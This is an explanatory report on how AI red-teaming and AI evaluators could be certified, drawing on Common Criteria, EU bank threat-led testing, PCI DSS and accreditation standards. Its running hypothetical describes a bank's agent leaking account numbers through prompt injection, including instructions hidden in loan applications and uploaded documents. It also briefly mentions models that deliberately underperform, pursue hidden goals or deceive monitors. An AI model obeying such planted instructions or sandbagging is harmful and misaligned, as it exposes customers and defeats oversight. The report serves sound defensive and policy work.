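
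The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not require a new one.

The bank could use such a plan for small updates to its agent, such as rewording the hidden instructions or adding a new type of account enquiry. After each change, the bank would replay the old attacks, commission new ones from an outside team, and restore the previous version if an account number leaked. The regulator would check the procedure once and then inspect a few of the results, which would be far more practical than issuing a fresh approval every month.

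But a fixed set of attacks doesn't stay useful for years the way a good set of test scans does, so the bank's plan would have to specify who invents new attacks and how much time they get. An agent can also become unsafe without being changed, when somebody publishes a new attack technique. Section 524B's duty to monitor for weaknesses and patch them would deal with that better than a change control plan.

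The plan also depends on the manufacturer controlling the changes, but the bank rents its model, and the supplier might alter it without warning. The supplier would face a greater difficulty, because a new version of a general-purpose model may be able to do things that nobody predicted when the plan was written. A list of permitted changes would therefore be either too narrow to use or too vague to protect anyone.

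Even a sensible-looking list of low-risk changes could include a risky one. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance gives examples of changes that are generally unlikely to affect a device's security, including a new algorithm in software whose structure and connections stay the same. That is reasonable for a stroke detector. But replacing the language model in a bank's agent could fit the same description, and the new model might follow a malicious instruction that the old one had always refused.

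## What does mandatory security testing of software show?

Governments, regulators and card companies already require some businesses to let testers attack their software. Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, covers products such as firewalls and smart cards. EU law requires the most important banks to undergo months of secret attacks on their live systems, and the card companies require a yearly penetration test of systems that handle card numbers. These schemes set things such as the strength of the attacker, the length of the test or the date of the next one, without dictating every attack. Common Criteria's method of scoring an attack is the most useful part to borrow for AI models. The bank tests are a better pattern for agents inside companies, though most companies couldn't afford them.

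### How Common Criteria works

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are a catalogue of security requirements, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, tells evaluators how to check them. Governments enforce the scheme mainly as customers. In the United States, certification decides which products agencies can buy for national security systems, as Patel explains in *SoK* (2026), a former evaluator's study of how evaluations go wrong. An evaluation goes roughly like this:

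1. The vendor chooses a **protection profile**, a list of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. It also writes a document stating exactly which parts of its own product the evaluation will cover.
2. The vendor hires a laboratory. The laboratory needs accreditation and a licence from its national scheme, but the vendor chooses and pays it.
3. Evaluators install the product by following the vendor's manual. They run the tests that the profile prescribes, then look for weaknesses and try to exploit them.
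4. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, but only up to the second of seven assurance levels unless a certificate follows a protection profile that the countries developed together. Under this limit, if France certifies that a smart card resists the most capable attackers, the United States accepts the certificate only as evidence that the card resists the weakest. European countries recognise higher levels among themselves, and the EU now runs its own version of the scheme.

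A certificate can also cover less than a buyer assumes, because the vendor sets its scope in step 1. The provider of the bank's customer-service agent could include the language model but leave out the account-lookup tool, where the leak was. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products refer to one another, found that some vendors who learned of a vulnerability narrowed the certified scope instead of fixing it.

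### Scoring an attack

Under Common Criteria's methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators begin the attack stage by searching public sources for weaknesses the product might have. They turn each one into a test and record it in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat. They can also improvise as they learn more. *CEM:2022* acknowledges that evaluators may be unable to describe their search in advance, so it makes each test repeatable but does not assume that two evaluators would think of the same tests.

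If an attack works, the evaluators rate how difficult it was by adding up points for five factors. The methodology gives the example of a terminal that asks for a code of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7-6-5-4. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets the count every five minutes, so an attacker who guesses once a minute never triggers the lock and finds the code in about 42 hours on average.

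The table gives scores for that attack and for the earlier hypothetical result in which two experienced attackers took nine days to get an account number out of the bank's agent.

| Factor | Range of points | Code terminal | Bank's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to a week: 1 | Up to two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
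| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** | **8** |

Vulnerability analysis has five levels, and a product fails a level if any successful attack scores below that level's minimum. The minimum is 10 for levels 1 and 2, 14 for level 3, 20 for level 4 and 25 for level 5. The terminal and the agent would therefore fail at every level. To pass even the lowest, the agent would have to resist an expert for more than two weeks, because an attack that took that long would score 4 points for time and 6 for expertise.

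This sets a pass mark for open-ended attacks, which the AI documents lack, but the score depends on the evaluator's judgement. The methodology's own example reports a total of 1, although it describes access to the terminal as "easy", which is worth another point in its table. Strictly, "easy" means less than a day of access, so 42 hours should count as "moderate", which would make the total 5. The terminal fails with any of these totals, but the same choice could decide the result for the bank's agent. If the bank watches for suspicious chats and locks accounts, an evaluator might rate nine days of access as "moderate", worth 4 points. The total would rise to 12, and the agent would pass levels 1 and 2.

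Common Criteria describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets national authorities adjust them. Scores also go out of date. If the two attackers published the message that worked, any customer could paste it into the chat window in a minute, and the same attack would score 0.

### What certification costs and achieves

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) report in *sec-certs* that an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Preparation accounts for some of the delay. Patel describes evaluators who follow the vendor's manual until they get stuck and have to reset the device, and vendors who claim a dozen encryption options when the product offers nine. Each correction can reopen the review.

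Janovsky and colleagues automatically matched 5,356 certificates with the main US database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 products. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. The matching is approximate, and some vulnerabilities may have been in parts of the product that the certificate didn't cover, but the figure is still troubling because the certification process starts with a search of public sources. The low number of affected products is not very reassuring either, since makers of smart cards rarely report flaws to that database.

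Products that had passed stricter vulnerability analysis tended to have less severe flaws (a correlation of −0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1), but only slightly fewer of them (−0.08). This is some evidence that the scheme works, but the researchers did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. Vendors that aim for a high certification level may build better products anyway.

Even evaluations at the highest levels can miss a flaw for years. In 2024 a researcher disclosed EUCLEAK, a weakness in the cryptographic software of Infineon, a German chip maker. It allowed someone with physical access to a security key to copy the secret inside. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the top level. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency needed new software and a new certification.

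At the lower levels, evaluators are supposed to test only for attacks within the reach of the assumed attacker and to report anything more difficult as a residual weakness. The results of the search for known flaws also go out of date quickly. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to repeat the search if 30 days have passed before the final report.

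The certificate applies to one version in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, the customer can either install it and run a version that isn't certified, or keep the certified version with its vulnerability. Certificates can be extended to minor updates, but Patel notes that the procedure is slower than attackers are.

European countries have a faster alternative for simpler cases. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a method that sets out in advance the estimated work for each task and the skill evaluators need. France's version has traditionally allowed about 25 working days, plus extra time for cryptography. Evaluators find what they can in that time, which limits the cost and gives every vendor roughly the same amount of scrutiny, but a patient attacker can keep looking for longer.

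### Threat-led tests of banks

In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing a bank by attacking it as a criminal group or hostile state would. National authorities could choose whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the most important financial companies. Its Article 26 requires a test on live systems at least every three years, and lets the authority adjust the interval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and follows TIBER-EU closely. Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls the regulation's standards the first harmonised EU standards for this kind of testing across the financial sector.

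The duty covers banks that regulators class as systemically important, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, and some exchanges and insurers. The authority can exempt a company whose risks don't justify a test. For a bank, it works like this:

1. **Preparation.** The authority notifies the bank, which has three months to submit a plan and six to propose a scope. The bank sets up a small control team and keeps the test secret from everyone else. The security staff who will have to detect the attack, known as the blue team, must not know about it.
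2. **Threat intelligence.** An outside firm studies who might attack this bank and how. It typically takes about four weeks. The bank then selects at least three scenarios, which between them must threaten the availability, accuracy and confidentiality of its data. One can be based on an imagined future threat.
3. **Attack.** The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password, so that they can test the defences further in.
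4. **Closure.** The testers report within four weeks. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team writes its own report, and the two sides replay the attack together.
5. **Repair.** The bank has eight weeks from the authority's acceptance of those reports to submit a plan that gives the cause of each problem, the proposed remedy and who is responsible for it.

A bank that used all this time would need about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's approvals.

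The authority takes part throughout but doesn't carry out the attack. It assigns a test manager and a deputy, and it approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan. The rules encourage authorities not to have these two people also supervise the bank during the test, partly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn.

Article 27 of DORA requires testers to have a good reputation, proven expertise and professional insurance. They must either hold certification from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. The Commission's regulation requires an external team to have a manager with at least five years of experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and two more testers with at least two years each. The team must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and the firm must supply five references. The bank must show the authority this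 evidence before signing a contract, and it can't hire the testers if the authority finds them unsuitable. In exceptional circumstances, a bank that can't find qualified testers may use others if it takes measures to reduce the risk.

A bank may use its own staff as testers if the authority approves and finds no conflict of interest. The team needs a leader and at least two others, who must all have worked for the bank or its group for the past year. Every third test must use external testers, and a mixed team counts as internal. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use external testers. The threat intelligence must always come from outside, so employees can't choose only the threats they already know how to stop.

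These tests have no pass mark. When one ends, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried it out properly. The attestation lists the dates, the business functions in scope and the number of days of attack, but not whether the testers got in. A bank that lost control of its payment system could receive the same attestation as one that caught the testers at once, though its supervisor would know the result and expect repairs. Because individual results stay confidential, outsiders have little evidence of how much these tests improve security.

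### Payment cards and a certified company's breach

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. It comes from a council that five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded in 2006. The card companies enforce it through contracts with the banks that process payments for shops, and those banks require the shops to comply. A shop that doesn't comply may have to pay charges and could ultimately lose the ability to accept cards. Nevada law also requires compliance with the current version of the standard.

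WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*, an online copy of one PCI DSS clause, requires a test from outside the network at least every 12 months and after any significant change. The tester can be an employee or an outsider but must be qualified and organisationally independent. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* sets the same conditions for tests from inside the network. The company writes its own test method, which must take account of threats from the past 12 months, according to the testing firm Blaze Infosec. Synack's *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements* explains that the company must then correct exploitable weaknesses and have the tester check the repair.

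The standard sets no minimum number of days. It also treats different kinds of tester very differently:

- The **assessor**, who reviews a large company's compliance, must work for a firm that the council has approved, hold recognised qualifications in security and auditing, and pass the council's exam.
- A firm that runs the automated **scans** required every three months must pass a yearly trial on a test network with planted weaknesses.
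- The **penetration tester** needs no approval from the council and no particular certificate. According to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*, the assessor asks about the tester's experience, methods and tools and then forms an opinion.

The council therefore examines the people who read the reports and run the software more strictly than the people who do the creative work. It can place an assessor's firm under remediation, a status shown on its public list, or withdraw the firm's approval. It first withdrew approval in 2011, from an American firm called Chief Security Officers.

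A company can pass a compliance assessment while intruders are in its network, as happened at Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor. In 2007, attackers got in through a web form on the company's corporate site using SQL injection, in which someone types database commands where the form expects ordinary text. The standard already required companies to guard against that technique. In April 2008, with the intruders already in its corporate network, Heartland passed its yearly assessment by Trustwave, an approved assessor. Heartland disclosed the break-in in January 2009, and prosecutors later put the total at about 130 million stolen card numbers.

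Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and maintained that no company had yet been compliant when it was breached. On that reasoning, any breach shows that the company had stopped following the standard, so a breach can never show that the standard itself failed. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, blamed the assessors and called their audits "of no value whatsoever". In 2018, two insurers that had paid Heartland $30 million sued Trustwave, alleging that it had missed the intrusion. Trustwave disputed the allegation.

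Carr had a commercial interest in blaming someone else, and an assessor sees only part of a company for a limited time. But the weak web form was on the corporate network, away from the payment systems. A penetration test confined to those systems could have missed it, while testers free to look for any way in might well have tried it.

### What each scheme fixes

| | Common Criteria | Threat-led testing | PCI DSS |
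|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Prescribed tests, then a search for weaknesses | Set phases and at least three scenarios | The company's own written method |
| Effort | Depends on the assurance level | At least 12 weeks of attack, normally every three years | Yearly and after significant changes; no minimum length |
| Attacker | A level of ability, scored in points | Groups likely to target this bank | Outsiders and insiders; recent threats |
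| Tester | Licensed laboratory | Minimum experience; authority can refuse | Qualified and independent, without a licence |
| Remedy | No certificate while an attack scores too low | Repair plan for the authority | Correct exploitable flaws and test again |
| Left to judgement | Product boundary, choice of attacks, borderline scores | Choice of attacks, seriousness of the findings | Most of the method, the depth and the tester's skill |

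PCI DSS is the easiest scheme to apply to thousands of companies because it leaves so much about the test unspecified. For the same reason, a company can buy a cheap test and still comply. DORA avoids this by involving a public authority before the simulated attack begins, when it can still reject a weak team or a scope that omits the difficult parts.

### What would suit AI models

For a general-purpose model, attack-potential scoring, which evaluators already use, would provide the measure of effort that ZEW's economists proposed. One easy, reliable attack can outweigh a thousand failures, and the code terminal shows that the method can also score attacks that work only some of the time. If a message gets past a model's safeguards once in 100 attempts, and an attacker can send one a minute, success takes about 100 minutes on average, which adds no points for time to the attack's score.

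The points would need adjusting. For automated attackers, computing cost might have to replace some of the points for time. A powerful attack tool would drop from 7 points to none once somebody released it, so evaluators would have to rescore old attacks regularly. Since participants in a large public competition broke every model they attacked, a strict pass mark might keep every current model off the market. A regulator could begin by requiring developers to publish the lowest score of any successful attack for each kind of harm.

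The prescribed tests of Common Criteria would transfer less well. They work through a list, such as the encryption options that a firewall supports. Patel points out that a learned model's behaviour is not a list, and that it is unclear what a requirement for such a component should state. A refusal is also hard to interpret. A firewall that rejects a forged certificate because of an unrelated error has not passed the test. Similarly, a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may have recognised the danger or misread the question, and a small change of wording would show which.

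A fixed-time evaluation would be more realistic than a full certificate, because it could finish before the developer replaced the model. The report could state the number of expert days, the kind of access the evaluators had and the score of the easiest attack. Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale for AI audits, with four assurance levels that depend on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. They consider the two highest levels technically out of reach for now. The two scales would complement each other, since a high attack score means little if the company gave the evaluators a specially protected version.

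### What would suit agents inside companies

How dangerous an agent is depends on its surroundings: the documents it reads, the tools it can use and the employees who trust its answers. Threat-led testing covers all of these. In the bank's case, an intelligence firm might report that a criminal group was hiding instructions in loan applications. The testers would submit such an application through the normal website and try to reach customer records. The security staff wouldn't be told about the test, so it would also show whether they noticed the attack.

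Leg-ups would be particularly useful. If the agent resisted every hidden instruction for three weeks, the control team could let the testers control it to find out how much harm a hijacked agent could do. Somebody will eventually find wording that hijacks the agent, so the bank needs to know whether the lookup tool would stop the theft.

Testing a live system carries risks that testing a copy filled with fictitious customers avoids. DORA's rules require a risk assessment beforehand and a clean-up afterwards, and the control team can suspend the test. An agent would need further limits, such as a cap on payments, because it acts faster than a control team can phone the testers.

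Three years between tests is too long for an agent. PCI DSS's rule of testing every year and after each significant change is better, provided the regulator counts a new model or tool as significant. For most companies, this kind of yearly test would be enough if, as under DORA, testers needed a minimum level of experience and an authority could reject them. The full 12-week test makes sense for agents that could move large sums or shut down an essential service.

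Existing law may already require some banks to include AI agents in security tests. The DORA rules don't exempt AI, and a bank must list the computer systems that support each function in the test. If a systemically important bank lets an agent handle payments and the test covers payments, the agent belongs on that list.

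## How would AI evaluators be certified?

An international system for checking laboratories, auditors and certifiers has existed for decades, and AI evaluators could join it. So far its main AI-specific rules cover auditors who certify how a company manages its AI. No internationally recognised method exists for showing that a red team is good at its job. California has told a state agency to write criteria for AI evaluators by January 2028, and private groups offer their own schemes. The best way to judge a red team is probably to hide known weaknesses in a system, give it to several teams and compare what they find.

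Buyers currently have little information for judging AI evaluators. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". An evaluator may have a superb LinkedIn profile, but the client can't tell whether they have ever done an evaluation. A very large company usually calls one of a few well-known firms. A medium-sized bank may not know whom to call, or may find that those firms are busy.

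### The chain of accreditation

A certifier vouches for a product, an organisation or a person. An accreditation body vouches for certifiers and laboratories. Most countries have a national one, such as UKAS in Britain, DAkkS in Germany or ANAB in the United States, and ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for them. Suppose a laboratory wants accreditation to red-team banking agents:

1. It applies for a defined scope, such as prompt-injection tests of chat agents, and submits its written methods.
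2. Assessors from the accreditation body read the documents, visit the laboratory and watch its staff carry out a test.
3. The laboratory corrects any faults, and people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it.
4. The assessors return at least every two years, and the body repeats the full assessment within five.

An accreditation body is not allowed to sell the kind of testing or certification it accredits. Each EU country has only one such body, so laboratories there can't normally choose a lenient one. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete.

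Accreditation bodies check one another through international associations. A team from other countries evaluates each body, and those that pass sign an arrangement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. ILAC ran the arrangement for laboratories and inspectors, and IAF ran the one for certifiers, until the two associations combined in 2026. If such an arrangement covered red-teaming, a bank in Frankfurt could rely on a report from an accredited laboratory in Singapore without inspecting the laboratory itself. Governments could still reject the report.

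Five standards cover the organisations below the accreditation body.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Their job in the case of the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Attack the agent by a defined method and report the results |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine the agent and judge whether it meets a requirement |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Check how the bank organises its AI work |
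| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Review the evidence and certify one version of the agent |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | Examine individual red-teamers |

### Which standard fits a red team

ISO/IEC 17025 suits the repeatable part of the work. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid, to estimate its measurement uncertainty and to keep records that would let someone repeat the test. A laboratory that runs 500 written scenarios against the bank's agent and counts the leaks could meet those requirements. A laboratory that has an expert improvise for ten days would find it much harder, because it would have to show how reliably improvisation finds weaknesses.

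Inspection under ISO/IEC 17020 is a better match for the improvised part of red-teaming, because the standard allows inspectors to rely on professional judgement when a requirement is general. ETSI's rule that an AI system must withstand adversarial attacks is very general. But the result would then depend heavily on the inspector's competence, which nobody can yet measure.

A sensible scheme would probably use 17025 for scripted and automated attacks and 17020 for the open-ended campaign. If the bank wanted a certificate for the agent, a product certifier could review both reports under ISO/IEC 17065. That standard requires someone who didn't do the evaluation to make the final decision.

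A management certificate can't replace red-teaming, because the auditor doesn't attack the agent. The certificate also covers an organisation, whereas a red-team result applies to one version of one system. To prevent confusion between the two, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies to put the certifier's mark on a product or a laboratory's test report. A bank that displayed its ISO/IEC 42001 mark in the agent's chat window as proof of safety would be misusing it.

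### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, was the first standard to add AI-specific rules to the certification chain. It applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and supplements the general rules for such bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

The certifier has to show that its audit teams understand AI technology and its life cycle, the risks and effects of AI systems, the relevant law and the client's line of business. No one person has to know all of this, since a team can bring in a technical expert. The standard doesn't require anyone on the team to be able to break into an AI system. It has rules for working out how long an audit should take.

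According to Sensiba, an American audit firm, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification in September 2024, the year before the rules in ISO/IEC 42006 appeared.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments draw on ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, when deciding who may verify AI systems. The standard's competence rules could help, but red-teaming is more like laboratory testing than management auditing. The paper also states that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist, which is fair for red teams but too sweeping for management auditors.

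### A proficiency test for red teams

Chemistry laboratories show that they are competent through proficiency testing. For example, an organiser sends the same water sample, with a known amount of lead, to dozens of laboratories and compares their answers. ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules for organisers, and accredited laboratories have to take part where suitable tests exist.

Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests for AI evaluators, modelled on those in forensic science. The card companies already do something similar with firms that run automated security scans. For red teams, it could work like this:

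1. The organiser builds a banking agent with fictitious customers and plants ten weaknesses in it. One might be a lookup tool that accepts any account number, and another a tendency to obey instructions in uploaded documents.
2. It checks that each weakness works reliably enough for a good team to notice, and freezes the version.
3. Five teams receive identical copies, the same background information and ten working days.
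4. Each team reports what it found and how to reproduce it.
5. The organiser replays every reported attack many times and then scores the teams.

Suppose a team passes if it finds at least six planted weaknesses and makes no more than two false reports.

| Team | Planted weaknesses found | False reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | Pass |
| B | 7 | 0 | Pass |
| C | 7 | 6 | Fail |
| D | 6 | 1 | Pass |
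| E | 2 | 0 | Fail |

Team C is as good as Team B at finding weaknesses, but nearly half of its reports would waste the bank's time. Team E's result is unlikely to be bad luck, because a team with a 70% chance of finding each weakness, independently of the others, has about one chance in 600 of finding two or fewer. The same team would find nine or more about 15% of the time, so Team A may be no better than Team B.

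Ten weaknesses are also too few for a fair pass mark. With a pass mark of six, a good team that finds 70% of weaknesses on average would fail about 15% of the time, while a mediocre team that finds half of them would pass about 38% of the time. With 40 weaknesses and a pass mark of 24, the error rates fall to about 6% and 13%. The organiser would have to spread the 40 over several agents, because a single agent with that many weaknesses would leak no matter what the team typed.

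The teams will also find weaknesses that nobody planted, so comparing laboratories provides some evidence about the system itself. If Team A finds six of these weaknesses and Team B finds five, with three in common, a method biologists use to count fish gives an estimated total of 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. The two teams have found eight between them, so about two remain. This is likely to be an underestimate, because teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones.

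Realistic weaknesses are hard to plant in a test model. If the organiser trains a model to misbehave whenever it sees a nonsense word, finding the word takes more luck than skill. Anthropic ran a better exercise in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A team's score therefore applies only to the kind of access it had.

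Teams may also try harder when they know someone is grading them. Kalkar and colleagues propose including unannounced proficiency tests in an evaluator's routine work where feasible. To test a red team, the organiser could pose as an ordinary client, though that is expensive if the job takes ten days.

### Assurance levels and an accreditation programme

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for audits of frontier AI companies and a programme for accrediting the auditors. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Co-authors come from universities, evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and the testing company UL Solutions. Some of these organisations could gain business from the plan, although they know the work well.

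The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can use | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an outside connection, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
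| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

Auditors do limited red-teaming at AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale. At AAL-2 they red-team more extensively, look for models that deliberately underperform, and check that the audited model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

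Auditors would be accredited through a programme separate from the levels used to grade audits. Individuals would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add specialisms such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation could earn accreditation through its qualified staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work.

The proposal requires accredited organisations for AAL-2 audits, whereas a small team would be enough for AAL-1. It projected that AAL-2 audits would become feasible by mid-2026, but nobody has yet set up the accreditation programme they would rely on.

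### AEF-1 and AIUC-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, announced the network's launch in an invitation titled *AI Evaluator Forum*, along with AEF-1, a new standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 concerns the conditions under which evaluators work. Brundage and colleagues say it covers the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and restrictions on publication.

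SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, helped develop AEF-1 and explains how it follows the standard. It asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters. If it considers its access inadequate, it says so in its public report. As an extra precaution of its own, it keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on the private and shared tasks, which could reveal whether a developer has trained on the shared ones.

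These are good working rules, and readers of a report that follows them can judge how much the evaluator could see. But an evaluator can follow all of them and still be a mediocre attacker. SecureBio also reports its own compliance, which no accreditation body verifies.

AIUC-1, the private certification scheme for AI agents, is closer to what the bank needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for agents, owns it. According to Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, people from Anthropic founded AIUC and developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. AIUC-1 complements SOC 2, a type of report overseen by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) that covers a supplier's general controls but not the risks specific to agents.

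KPMG reports that one of its agent platforms went through more than 900 tests for prompt injection, hallucinations, unsafe content and other problems before it was certified under the scheme. A buyer would also want to know how many of the tests were prompt injections, who devised them and whether the attackers changed their approach when an attack failed.

AIUC accredits the auditors itself, outside the international chain, which can confuse clients. Sensiba, for example, holds two accreditations. ANAB accredited the firm in May 2025 to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and AIUC has since provisionally accredited it for AIUC-1. ANAB must follow ISO/IEC 17011 and is accountable to foreign peers, while AIUC's accreditation rests on its own authority. However, AIUC updates its standard every quarter, which no ISO committee could do. An insurer also has a reason to want good tests, since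 it pays when a certified agent it has insured causes a loss.

### Verification organisations in American law

An **independent verification organisation** (IVO) is an expert body that a government recognises as fit to assess AI systems. Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes the idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill on IVOs.

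Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), explain how to apply and decide how it will suspend those that fall short. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't mention red-teaming or proficiency tests, but the agency has to consider existing standards, so it could require both ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and a passing score on a proficiency test.

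This law doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may offer audits. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must supply information, pay an annual fee and follow independence rules. None of these requirements tests skill. A red team that only tries to extract account numbers from the bank's agent might not need to register, because it isn't assessing compliance with a state law.

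The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. SB 813 partly addresses the objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable.

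Kalkar and colleagues report that, from 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by outsiders who are "competent" and "financially independent", but the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. An Illinois developer could partly solve this problem by choosing an IVO approved in California, where developers don't have to hire one. Connecticut is trying a smaller pilot with up to five IVOs. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would have the Department of Commerce license IVOs to assess the largest developers every six months.

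Kalkar and colleagues recommend limiting each designation to a category of work, so that an organisation approved to assess AI tutors wouldn't automatically be allowed to test a company's defences against hackers. Two of the four authors, including Chowdhury, work for the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, which might apply for such a designation. The recommendation is still sound, and accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 already works this way.

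### Credentials for individual red-teamers

In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government considered certifying professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It preferred starting with professionals, since it judged AI assurance too immature for the other two options. It planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support professional certification.

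Several credentials are already available. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, offers one in AI governance, and ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched one in AI auditing in 2025. Both rely on written exams. Kalkar and colleagues suggest the IAPP credential as a model for a "Certified Evaluation Professional". It could suit the planning and reporting parts of the job, but someone who knows governance well may still be unable to extract account numbers from a poorly protected agent.

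The SecOps Group, a security training company, sells an exam in which candidates attack AI applications. In the OSCP, an older exam in conventional hacking, candidates have almost 24 hours to break into unfamiliar computers and another 24 to write a report. An AI version could use a new agent with planted weaknesses for each sitting.

The organisation running such an exam would need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 to fit into the international accreditation system. That standard requires evidence that the exam measures the right skills, and it doesn't let a certifier make its own training course the only route to certification. Companies that earn most of their money from courses may dislike the second rule.

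A personal credential also doesn't cover the conditions that depend on the employer. Even a brilliant tester won't find much in two days with no access to logs and a manager who wants a short report. The rules for bank testers require minimum experience from individuals and references from the firm, which is probably the right approach for AI too.

### Practical limits

**There are few qualified evaluators**, and according to Kalkar and colleagues they overlap heavily with the staff and contractors of the leading AI companies. If this small group writes the first exams, it will tend to pass people who think as it does. Proficiency tests help because an outsider who finds nine of ten planted weaknesses has shown skill, whether or not the examiners know him. Brundage and colleagues would recruit academic researchers, including graduate students, and train them in auditing. A government that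 made accreditation compulsory before enough people had passed would repeat the shortage that followed Europe's medical device reform.

Accreditation also doesn't give an evaluator **access to a model**. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and what kind, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, inside their companies. This would help the evaluators who are selected, but the developers would still select them. Kalkar and colleagues want a neutral authority to settle access disputes. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information.

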